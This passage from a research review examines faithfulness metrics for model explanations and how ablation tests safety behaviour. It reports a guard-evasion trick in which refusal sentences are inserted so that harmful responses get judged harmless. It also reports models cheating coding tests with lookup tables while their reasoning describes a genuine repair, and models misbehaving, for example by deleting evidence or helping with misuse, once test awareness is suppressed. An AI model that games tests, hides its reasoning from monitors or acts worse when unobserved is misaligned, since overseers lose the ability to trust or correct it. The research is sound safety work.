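The score does no better than chance at telling faithful from post-hoc reasoning when the answer is wrong, and it tends to rate post-hoc reasoning as more faithful when the answer is correct. Among correct answers, deleting a step changed the probability by an average of 0.230 when the annotators judged the reasoning faithful, and by 0.405 when they judged it post-hoc. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved the problem can work out the answer again after a step is deleted, while a model that is justifying an answer it had already fixed cannot. If so, the score penalises the first model for being able to reach the answer another way.

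However, human labels are a questionable standard. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, and their argument applies to these annotators too. The annotators may also have known which answers were correct. About 69 per cent of the texts they called unfaithful led to wrong answers, and whether an answer was wrong predicted their labels better than the step-removal score did, even when the direction of that score was reversed.

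Angdembay and colleagues therefore tried a second test that needed no annotators. They took problems that a model had got wrong, asked them again with a hint towards the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal score again favoured these texts over ordinary correct solutions, with probabilities of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. The researchers acknowledge that the ordinary solutions all came from problems the model had solved unaided, so one would expect only small changes after deletion.

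The two tests are good evidence that step removal measures how much an answer depends on the text, and that this can differ sharply from whether the text accurately describes where the answer came from. They are weaker evidence about how often the score is wrong in practice. The reversed pattern almost disappeared on difficult biology questions, one of the benchmark's four subject areas.

### What a monitor needs

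The best defence of these tests comes from monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the chain of thought for signs of trouble. The monitor reads only that text, and a model that can reach its answer without the text may never state its real reasons there. Jia and Mu give this as a reason to measure how much the answer depends on the chain of thought, as do Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*.

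On this view, a low score for a redundant model can be correct. Suppose a chain of thought accurately describes how a model solved a problem, but the model could also have solved it without writing anything. The explanation is faithful in this case, but a monitor should still be concerned, because the model could leave its reasons out of the text next time.

The accuracy floor is also less of a flaw when the score is used for oversight. A model that answers 96 per cent of questions correctly without written reasoning does not need it for those questions. Although that is a poor reason to call its explanations unfaithful, it does suggest that oversight should not rely on them alone.

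This defence works for tests that remove the whole chain of thought, since an answer that survives must come from computation outside the text. It is much weaker for tests that delete one sentence. If a model states its reason in five sentences, deleting one may change nothing, but a monitor can still read the other four. Repetition within the text does not hinder a monitor and may help it. Redundancy is worrying when the text duplicates computation that the monitor cannot see.

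Dependence is also not enough to make a chain of thought faithful. Jia and colleagues argue that a faithful chain of thought must meet three conditions: it contains enough to determine the answer, it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the answer depends on it. A model could follow its written reasoning closely and still fail the second condition by leaving out a hint that shaped that reasoning.

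Even removing the whole chain of thought can rank models in the wrong order. On science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent, as judged by four language models. Yet blocking the answer's access to the chain of thought changed the output distribution less in Qwen3, which made it appear less faithful. A score based on gradients, which compares how sensitive the answer is to the reasoning and to the prompt, put the two models in the expected order. This is only one pair of models, so it shows that the removal score can fail but not that the gradient score is generally reliable.

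Jia and Mu add that on easy tasks the text has little influence on the answer, and that on hard tasks the model may follow an error to its conclusion before a monitor can intervene. The problem on hard tasks is less serious where someone can hold back the answer until the monitor has read the reasoning, and more serious for agents that act while they are still reasoning.

### Training for dependence on the text

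If dependence is useful for monitoring, developers might want to train for it. Basu and Chakraborty propose a training method that drops a random step from the reasoning and rewards the model if its answer changes. This reward favours fragile models. A model that checked a calculation by a second method, and so kept its answer when a step was dropped, would receive less reward than one whose answer changed.

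They tried the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 maths problems. The average reward was −0.14, or −0.13 with an added safeguard, compared with −0.34 for training on correctness alone. They present this as a sign that training can make a model depend more on individual steps, but they did not measure step necessity after training and leave that to later work.

During training, they used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to track how much dropping a step changed the model's probabilities for its answers. It stayed at about 0.0000035, so the answers still hardly depended on any single step. The safeguard could not have had any effect, because it was supposed to stop this measure from falling below −0.05, and KL divergence is never negative.

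Jia and colleagues took a less direct approach in May 2026. They did not reward dependence at all. Their models earned reward for correct answers or, in a programming task, for code that passed the visible tests. What they changed was how the model learned from that reward. Ordinary training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer, including direct links from the prompt to the answer that bypass the reasoning. They tried four ways of discouraging those links:

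- block the answer's attention to the prompt while computing the update
- leave attention as it is, but stop the update from strengthening those connections
- let only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the update
- distort the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, so that the prompt becomes a less reliable source

In the programming task, the model receives faulty code and some tests, and it can cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs while its reasoning describes a genuine repair. The modified training made this kind of cheating more visible in the reasoning, as intended. It also made the use of a professor's guess more visible in a task where arithmetic problems came with one. This helps with monitoring, even though the models may still cheat.

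Their measures of information flow also improved. This is weaker evidence than a change in what the model discloses in its reasoning, because those measures assess much the same links between prompt and answer that the training suppresses.

In some settings, the modified training made models less likely to adopt a wrong hint in the prompt. But if their answers depend more on the written reasoning, an error in that reasoning should do more damage. Jia and Mu list several sources of such errors, including faulty tool outputs, retrieved documents and deliberate attacks.

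Existing models show a hint of this trade-off. Basu and Chakraborty showed models their own reasoning followed by a wrong answer and asked whether they agreed. Models with higher step scores tended to agree with the wrong answer more often (correlation 0.53, p = 0.09), but with only 11 models this could be chance. A developer who trains for dependence would therefore need to measure both how often the model follows an error planted in its reasoning and how often its shortcuts appear in that reasoning.

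## Safety behaviours tested by ablation

Evaluators also use ablation to study why a model behaves safely. They suppress an internal representation linked to refusal, deception or awareness of being tested, and check whether the behaviour changes. Mistakes matter more here because a developer may rely on the result when deciding whether to release a model.

### One refusal component or three

In an invented example, systems A and B both refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests. A refuses through a single component. B has three refusal components, B1, B2 and B3, and any one of them is enough to produce a refusal.

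| Removed | System A refuses | System B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| An unrelated component | 94% | 94% |
| One refusal component | 10% | 93% |
| Two refusal components | – | 90% |
| All three | – | 5% |

An explanation that names one refusal component is correct for both systems, but its removal score is 85 points for A and 2 points for B. In B, it scores barely higher than an explanation that names an unrelated component. With separate prompts for each condition, an evaluator would need about 2,200 harmful requests per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point fall at the 5 per cent significance level.

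Once B2 and B3 are gone, removing B1 causes an 85-point drop, the same as removing A's component. The two components do the same job, and the scores differ only because B has backup components.

System A also gets the higher score despite having a single point of failure. One fault disables most of A's refusals but would hardly affect B's. A is easier to inspect, because an auditor knows exactly which part to watch, but that doesn't make the explanation of A more accurate.

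### A shortcut in safety guards

A safety guard is a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and decides whether the response is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that one dataset used to train guards contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, none of which was labelled "harmful". A guard trained on this data could learn that any refusal sentence means the response is safe, even if harmful content follows.

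To test this, they inserted refusal sentences into harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. For 37.7 per cent of the harmful responses, at least one of three such sentences, placed at the start, made the guard WildGuard-7B switch its verdict to harmless. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.7 per cent.

The team then gave every attention head and MLP neuron in a guard an on-off switch. They trained the switches so that the parts left on would reproduce the guard's correct verdicts and the parts turned off, if run on their own, would reproduce its mistaken ones. Finally, they permanently disabled the second group, which made up 0.7 to 8.6 per cent of the components.

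| Average result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that a refusal sentence flips to "harmless" (seven guards) | 16.39% | 3.44% |
| Harmful responses that a refusal sentence flips to "refusal" (five guards) | 25.27% | 7.66% |
| F1 for recognising refusals in unaltered responses (five guards) | 87.06 | 86.58 |

No guard's refusal F1 changed by more than 2.11 points, so the guards could still recognise ordinary refusals. Training had used only sentences at the start of a response, but the errors also fell for sentences in the middle and at the end. On a dataset not used in training, the first error in the table fell from 17 to 4 per cent. This is good evidence that the disabled parts produced much of the shortcut.

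The study does not report the effect of disabling the same number of random components. The stable F1 scores partly make up for this, since general damage should have lowered them. But some guards also became more likely to label any response harmful. The smaller Llama Guard 3 model caught 77 per cent of harmful responses after the change, up from 64 per cent, but its reported scores imply that its precision fell from about 70 to about 56 per cent. That bias makes a guard's verdict harder to flip to "harmless", whether or not the guard has lost the shortcut.

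Ablation can also appear to succeed because it has damaged the model. When the team disabled only neurons in WildGuard, the refusal sentences at the start no longer flipped any verdicts. However, the guard then recognised only 30 per cent of harmful responses, which left fewer "harmful" verdicts to flip to "harmless". Disabling only attention heads preserved the guard's accuracy but left the error at 16 per cent. The team trained a new set of switches for each version, so the comparison cannot show whether heads and neurons act as backups for each other.

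Disabling the selected parts cut flips to "refusal" by 94 per cent in WildGuard but by 39 per cent in Qwen3Guard-8B. The explanation would therefore get a much lower removal score for Qwen3Guard. But disabling the same parts removed all of Qwen3Guard's flips to "harmless" when the sentence came at the start. The two errors seem to depend on partly different components, so the figure is probably low because the explanation doesn't match the behaviour measured, rather than because a backup took over.

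### Is refusal concentrated or spread out?

Unlike guards, which recognise refusals, chat models produce them. Earlier work that Feng and colleagues review suggests that this process is concentrated, but in several different senses. Arditi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity mediates refusal. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for refusal and for the harmfulness of a request, so a test of one does not cover the other.

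We can't tell from these findings whether a model is more like System A or System B, because many components can write along the same direction. If B1, B2 and B3 all did so, refusal would look concentrated when studying directions, even though it would look redundant when removing components. Several components could also act at once in the first few tokens, so concentration there doesn't rule out redundancy either.

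The guard study has a similar limit. Disabling 8.6 per cent of the components in a model with 7 billion parameters affects tens of thousands of neurons, some of which may duplicate each other.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat findings about how safety training works internally as hypotheses about particular models and interventions. They want researchers to validate internal indicators before using them as safety metrics. That caution seems right for refusal. Current evidence favours the view that refusal is concentrated in direction and position, but there is little evidence about how many components could each produce a refusal alone.

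### Suppressing awareness of a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than the company's earlier models. To estimate how much this awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic suppresses representations of it and checks whether the model behaves worse. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

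Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains the most detailed example. The main test used 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model played an assistant that had leaked company secrets and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any scenario, but in more than 80 per cent of them it remarked that it might be in a test.

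The researchers chose 14 directions that seemed related to this awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They obtained the other four by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on a contrasting prompt, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the model's activity away from one direction at a time, at every token.

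Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced the remarks about testing. The rate of misaligned actions rose to between 8 and 9 per cent at most, and for most directions it stayed at zero or reached 1 to 5 per cent. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model is not enough to explain the increase. This control matched the strength of the other features but not that of the four contrast directions, so it is a less exact comparison for those four.

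The effect was weaker elsewhere. On 50 prompts that tested for research sabotage, misaligned actions rose from none to one or a few. On a test about financial crimes, where the model mentioned testing only 10 per cent of the time, misaligned actions stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but not all of it. Even with suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse on the 100 scenarios than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without it, at about 11 per cent.

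For later models, the main evidence came from automated audits, in which another AI model creates scenarios and a grader scores the behaviour.

| Model | Suppressing awareness directions | Random controls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Modest rise in misaligned behaviour | Similar but weaker effects |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Moderate rise for one direction out of four | Much smaller effects |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Moderate rise for all three directions | Smaller or no significant effects |

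The random-feature controls changed the conclusion for Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged that some of the increase, though probably not all, came from pushing the model into an unusual state. Without the controls, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of awareness.

In Opus 4.6, the largest increases were in cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic inferred that the model might help with misuse more often in deployment than its tests suggest. It also suggested another explanation, that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. In that case the check would also work as a safeguard in deployment, and suppressing it would make the model look less safe than it is.

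In Anthropic's April 2026 results for Mythos Preview, most of the increase was again in cooperation with misuse, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with suppression. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 extended the method to awareness of being graded and reported that suppressing it changed how Mythos 5 communicates in coding tasks.

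### How to read 8 per cent, and how to read zero

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Sonnet 4.5's result of 8 per cent under suppression "more believable" than its original zero. This treats the 8 per cent as an estimate of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Anthropic justifiably draws a more limited conclusion.

The 8 per cent could be too high. Pushing activity away from a direction can take it past neutral, as zero ablation did in Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments. A model pushed away from "this is a test" may end up in a state that real use would never produce. In the scenario about leaked secrets, the suppressed model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about it, which is unusual for this model when it misbehaves. Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may have impaired the model's reasoning.

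It could also be too low, because the model may still recognise the test in some other way, as results from Opus 4.6 suggest. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, suppression almost eliminated its remarks about testing, and misaligned behaviour stayed near zero. Anthropic then used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words, on 50 random tokens from each transcript. Signs of awareness were much rarer with suppression but still fairly common. The threshold was low, since one sign in 50 tokens was enough for a transcript to count. Even so, the null result is weak evidence about what the model would do if it believed the scenario was real, though it does show that Opus 4.6 can stop mentioning the test without starting to commit blackmail.

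Comparisons between models are even less certain. Suppressing awareness of being tested had a smaller effect in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic inferred that this awareness was less salient in Opus 4.5. It noted that the two experiments used different directions and tests. The inference may be right, because Anthropic had removed training material that it suspected of encouraging awareness. But by the end of training, Opus 4.5 remarked on testing about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing one direction would also have had less effect if Opus 4.5 held the same information in more places.

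The same alternative explanation applies to a comparison of two versions of Sonnet 4.5. When representations of testing were suppressed, an earlier version misbehaved more than the final one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had improved for reasons unrelated to its awareness of being tested. But those representations had also become stronger during training, so they may have been harder to suppress in the final version.

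### Telling a wrong explanation from a backed-up one

Two further tests separate an irrelevant component from a cause with backups.

| Test | Irrelevant component | Cause with backups |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it alone | Little change | Little change |
| Remove it after removing the backups | Little change | Large change |
| Insert its signal where it is absent | Little change | The behaviour appears |

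Before running either, an evaluator needs a positive control, a case where the right answer is already known, to check that the intervention can work at all. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, made one by training a model to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a function handles) more often in tests than in deployment. When they suppressed its evaluation awareness, it behaved in tests as it would in deployment. They had computed the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so they had not fitted it to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

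A similar control would strengthen Anthropic's tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, suppressing directions for awareness and refusal did not change scores on two sets of practical biology questions. Anthropic accurately describes this as no evidence of sandbagging. The result would be better evidence that the models were not sandbagging if the same suppression had restored the scores of a model trained to underperform on those questions, but Anthropic reports no such control for this test.

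A positive control shows only that the method works on one model, but another model may hold the same information in several places.

Joint ablation addresses that problem. The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 suppressed one direction at a time, so several directions that back each other up could all have looked weak. Suppressing many at once is difficult because the strengths Anthropic used for the later models were already close to the point where the output became strange. A joint test would probably need a weaker push on each direction, and equally large groups of random directions as a control. Conditional co-ablation, which recovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small, could help choose which parts to suppress together. The joint result would also distinguish a backup from a counterweight.

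An evaluator can test a component by inserting a signal, without first finding the component's backups. Suppose System B is answering a harmless request and all three refusal components are inactive. Copying in B1's activity from a refusal should make System B refuse, while copying in an unrelated component's activity should have no effect. This method, called denoising, detects either branch of an OR gate.

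*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses steering both to induce and to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. If inducing awareness made a model more careful in a scenario it had treated as real, awareness could affect its behaviour even if suppressing awareness elsewhere had changed nothing.

But insertion can give false positives. A strong enough insertion may produce the behaviour by a route that the model never uses, and an idle backup would also pass the test. The evaluator should therefore check whether the signal varies with the behaviour when nobody intervenes. Anthropic did this with 1,000 responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that did not mention testing, the activity of four awareness features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. This supports a real but small role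 for those features and is more useful than the suppression result alone.

### When the low score is the right answer

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour may not care whether a part helped cause it. Suppose a developer correctly identifies a representation that contributes to deceptive answers, suppresses it, and finds that the model deceives people just as often. A low removal score then correctly indicates that suppressing this representation alone does not work as a safeguard, while a high faithfulness score could encourage the developer to rely on it.

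This is a good reason to keep reporting removal scores in safety assessments. The removal result is the main point of the guard study, because the study's purpose was to repair the guards. An incomplete account of the shortcut is still valuable if disabling the parts it covers prevents most of the errors.

The warning applies only to removing that part alone. A developer who concludes from the warning that the representation is irrelevant will leave it out when later trying to remove all the causes, and the attempt will fail. In System B, if the developer dismissed B1 and removed only B2 and B3, the system would still refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests.

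A representation with backups can also be useful for monitoring. If it is active whenever a model deceives someone, a monitor could use it to detect the deception, even though suppressing it would not stop the model from deceiving.

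## Scoring an explanation separately from the model's robustness

Removal scores reward an explanation when the output falls a lot. An alternative score could reward it for correctly predicting the size of the fall. An explanation of a redundant model can then score well by predicting that a single removal will change nothing.

### Predicting the fall

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this idea into a score called infidelity. The explanation gives each input feature a weight. For each removal, the tester adds up the weights of the removed features and compares the total with the actual fall in the output:

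infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

Lower is better, and the tester chooses which removals to average over.

Take one model whose output is on when A or B is on, and another whose output is on only when both are. There are three possible removals: A, B, or both. In the OR model, the falls are 0, 0 and 1. If A and B each have weight w, the explanation predicts w, w and 2w, so the summed squared error is

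w² + w² + (2w − 1)²

The error is smallest at w = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. In the AND model, every removal causes a fall of 1, and the error is smallest at w = 2/3, where it is also 1/3.

| Model | Falls (A, B, both) | Best weights | Summed squared error | Average fall, removing A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1 | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.0 |
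| A only | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The average fall makes the AND model look twice as well explained as the OR model, but the prediction error is the same for both. The errors would still be equal if the three removals counted unequally, because for every removal, the AND model's fall equals the number of removed inputs minus the OR model's fall. Subtracting each weight in one model's explanation from 1 therefore gives weights for the other model with errors of the same size on every removal.

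The remaining error of 1/3 comes from the format of the explanation, because a list of weights cannot express "or" or "and". An interaction term can. This is a third number, c, that counts only when both inputs are removed:

predicted fall = (a if A is removed) + (b if B is removed) + (c if both are)

Setting a = b = 0 and c = 1 describes the OR model exactly, and setting a = b = 1 and c = −1 does the same for the AND model, so both errors drop to zero.

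But a zero here proves little, because three adjustable numbers can fit any three falls. The test becomes meaningful when there are more removals than adjustable numbers and some of the removals weren't used to fit the explanation. Ten features, for example, allow 1,023 removals but have only 10 weights and 45 pairwise terms.

Infidelity with plain weights still depends partly on the model. The lowest possible error is 0 for the "A only" model in the table, but 1/3 for the redundant model. OR and AND also no longer tie when there are three inputs. Over the seven possible removals, the lowest summed error is 0.625 for OR and 1 for AND. The order reverses when this error is taken as a share of the summed squared falls, at 62.5 per cent for OR and 14 per cent for AND. Comparing raw infidelity between models is therefore risky too.

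The advantage of infidelity is that its best possible score is the same for every model. With enough interaction terms, a correct explanation reaches zero error whether or not the model is redundant. By contrast, no explanation of the two-input OR model can raise the model's average fall above 0.5.

### The choice of removals

Which explanation scores best depends on which removals the test includes. If the tester removes only one input at a time, the best weights for the OR model are 0 and 0, with no error, so an explanation on which neither A nor B matters would get a perfect score.

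Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of this. When features are removed one at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity records the effect of each removal. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, it is the gradient. For one particular weighting of all possible removals, it is the Shapley value.

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution to the fall over every order in which the features could be removed. In the OR model, A contributes 0 if it is removed before B and 1 if it is removed after, so its value is 1/2. In the AND model, A contributes 1 if it is removed before B and 0 if it is removed after, which also averages to 1/2. The same holds for B, so a reader could not tell redundancy from joint necessity using these values. The least-squares weights do differ, at 1/3 per feature in the OR model and 2/3 in the AND model.

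Shapley values also predict less well here, with a summed error of 1/2 in each model instead of 1/3. They have to add up to the total fall when everything is removed, which is sensible for sharing out credit, but predicting the effect of the next removal requires different numbers.

Shanklin and colleagues' proof that scores can disagree also shows why it is risky to test only single removals. Their model has four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Removing the last two together lowers it by 19, so they behave like backups for each other. The table compares three explanations by the two features each ranks highest.

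| Top two features | Infidelity, single removals (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation with a perfect infidelity score reproduces the falls from removing each of the four features alone, so it predicts a fall of 3 when features 3 and 4 are removed together. The actual fall is 19. Comprehensiveness detects the pair's redundancy because it removes both features at once. A removal score that includes joint removals can therefore test redundancy better than a prediction score that omits them.

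Domain knowledge can help in choosing which features to remove together. Yeh and colleagues remove square patches from an image instead of scattered pixels. They argue that deleting scattered pixels is not very meaningful, because the neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. For a film review, the equivalent would be to remove every sentence that states the verdict.

### Explanations known to be right or wrong

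A faithfulness score needs testing on cases where the right answer is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made such cases in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing the facts available to a model. In their example, one version of the model receives the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is right for one version and wrong for the other.

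Their measure, causal diagnosticity, is the share of pairs in which a score rates the right explanation above the wrong one for the same model, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for three of the chain-of-thought tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced, with Qwen2.5-7B before the slash and Gemma-2-9B after it.

| Change to the explanation | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
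|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it all with dots | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Keep only the first third | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |

Replacing the whole explanation was the only test that did significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. This is good evidence for using removal scores to choose between explanations of one model. The multi-step questions were hardest, probably because their right and wrong explanations share most of their wording.

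A fourth task, on analogies, is less informative because the edits often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by testing whether the right explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the wrong one. On the analogies, this was true less than half the time.

A score depends as much on how it records change as on what the tester removes. On fact-checking with Qwen, the dots test scored 0.500 when it counted only changed answers and 0.828 when it measured the fall in the answer's probability. If the model keeps its answer under both explanations, counting changed answers gives a tie. Small shifts in probability can still separate the two explanations, unless the model is fully redundant, in which case the probability wouldn't shift either.

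The results of testing a score can depend on how the test is designed. In an earlier version of their study, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures and concluded that all the scores often did no better than guessing. In that version, the dots test scored 0.280 on fact-checking with Gemma, compared with 0.893 in the published version. Counting ties as half could have raised 0.280 to 0.64 at most, so something else must also have changed. Zaman and Srivastava warn in the published version that results depend heavily on whether a rise in the answer's probability counts the same as a fall.

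Because each comparison uses a single model, none of this shows that scores are comparable between models.

### Making an exact explanation worse

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja tested scores for explanations of image classifiers. These explanations describe an image by concepts, such as a tyre or a headlight, and assign each concept an importance for each class. To score an explanation, a tester uses a formula to rebuild the classifier's output from the concepts, then compares the result with the real output.

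They first explained a classifier's last layer by its own weights, which is an exact explanation because the layer is linear. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and after that replaced the concepts too. A good score should get worse with each replacement. The table shows how often the rebuilt output had the same top class as the classifier's output.

| Way of rebuilding the output | Exact explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
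|---|---|---|---|
| Existing formula that ignores importances | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Existing formula with a trained network | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF, a weighted sum | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's formula, multiplies each concept's activity by its importance and adds up the results. When they randomised the importances, agreement on the top class hardly changed, but the rank correlation across all the classes fell from 1.00 to 0.13. The trained network failed differently, apparently using its roughly one million adjustable parameters to recover the right class from meaningless concepts.

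Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion scores because, they argue, nobody knows how to delete one concept without disturbing others, and a deletion can put the network in a state where its output means little. But they did not run the randomisation test on deletion scores, so we don't know whether those scores would have failed it. SURF avoids the problem of redundancy because it applies only to the last layer, where contributions add up and "A or B" cannot arise.

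### Comparison with random words

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared each explanation with 50 random word sets of the same size. Their test keeps the top fifth of the words and measures how much of the model's original support for its answer remains. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats.

The study tested seven language models on four English datasets, with one explanation method based on attention and one on gradients. When the remaining words were deleted, the explanation did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, which a raw score would not have revealed. Fourteen of those 18 used the gradient method.

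Replacing words with words from other texts, instead of deleting them, could reverse the result. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention-based explanation's win rate for Llama-3.2 was 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with replacement. For Qwen, it was about 77 per cent with both. On long film reviews, replacement mostly gave the higher win rate. The pair suggest that deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves very damaged text.

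Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rate with raw comprehensiveness for the written reasoning of ten large models. The two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and raw comprehensiveness was more favourable in 49 of those. Llama-70B, for example, had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on one set of common-sense questions but a win rate of only 19 per cent. Raw removal scores can therefore be too generous as well as too harsh, because removing any text tends to lower the output, even when the explanation has not identified the important text.

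Comparing an explanation with random sets of words does not solve the problem of redundancy. If any one of ten words in a 20-word review is enough for the verdict, an explanation that keeps four of those ten preserves the output perfectly, but so do about 96 per cent of random four-word sets. The explanation beats only the remaining 4 per cent, and Basu and Chakraborty's scale labels a win rate below 50 per cent "anti-faithful". Counting ties as half, as in causal diagnosticity, would give 52 per cent, which is close to random. Real outputs rarely tie exactly, but a low win rate on repetitive text may still mean only that many choices of words were equally good.

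### Order, size and planted redundancy

Explanations can rank features correctly but misstate the size of their effects. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models to predict house prices and 85 to predict wine quality. They kept the 16 house-price models and 27 wine-quality models with an error within 15 per cent of the best. They explained each model's predictions with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. They then changed one feature at a time.

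The feature with the largest weight moved the prediction more than the one with the smallest weight in 94 per cent of cases on the house-price data and 74 to 80 per cent on the wine data. But the ratio between the top two weights did not match the ratio between their effects in 33 to 70 per cent of cases. Between 26 and 33 per cent of the features with almost no weight still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation.

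Infidelity would catch these errors, most of which a ranking-based score would miss. Some may not be errors, though. SHAP divides joint effects between features, so its weights should not match the effects of single changes when features interact. Spieker and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to look further, not as proof of a bad explanation.

None of these four studies deliberately builds redundancy into a model, which would be the most direct test. A researcher could train two models to give the same answers on ordinary inputs, one that relies on a single cue and one that accepts either of two, then prepare a correct and a wrong explanation for each. A score that measures only the explanation should be the same for the two correct explanations and worse for both wrong ones. The calculation at the start of this section suggests that comprehensiveness would fail this test, and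 that infidelity would pass only if the explanations could include interaction terms and the test included joint removals.

### What the explanation claims

All these tests assume an agreed idea of what a correct explanation says. Shanklin and colleagues argue that no such agreement exists, and that this is why the scores conflict. They rewrite eight scores in a common form with three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The scores then fall into three groups according to the claim they test:

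- The weights predict or track changes in the output. Infidelity tests this.
- The output depends on the named features. Comprehensiveness and AOPC test this.
- The named features are enough to support the output. Sufficiency tests this.

Readers can't tell from a list of highlighted words which of these claims is intended. Shanklin and colleagues think the user's purpose has to determine that, and that whoever chooses a score should use that purpose to justify the choice.

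They apply this to the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the stated reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The short history and high credit use then have Shapley values of 2 each, while missed payments have 3 and enquiries 2.5, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting the credit use alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed problems.

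The penalty applies only when both factors are bad, and single removals handle that case well. If either bad factor were enough to trigger the penalty, single removals would credit neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice conflict and don't by themselves determine a score.

These notices are also meant to discourage discrimination, and the OR case matters for that purpose too. If a protected characteristic and an innocent factor were each enough to trigger the same penalty, a notice based on removing one factor at a time could omit both. An applicant deciding what to fix first might not mind, since changing either factor alone wouldn't help, but a regulator should, because the notice would not reveal that the protected characteristic was used.

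### Is the removal score biased?

Shanklin and colleagues' argument is a good defence of removal scores within one model. In the OR model, a comprehensiveness of 0 for "A" is the right score for the claim that the output depends on A. The explanation does equally badly on infidelity if we read it as a prediction. Giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0 produces a summed error of 1, because removing A does not switch the output off. Giving both a weight of 0 produces the same error.

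The defence does not extend to comparisons between models. Shanklin and colleagues count two scores as equivalent if stretching and shifting one gives the other, and they allow the stretch and shift to differ between models. By that rule, raw and normalised AOPC are equivalent whenever the normalised score is defined, since they rank the explanations of any one output identically. But they can rank two models in opposite orders, as they did for Edin and colleagues' OR and AND models.

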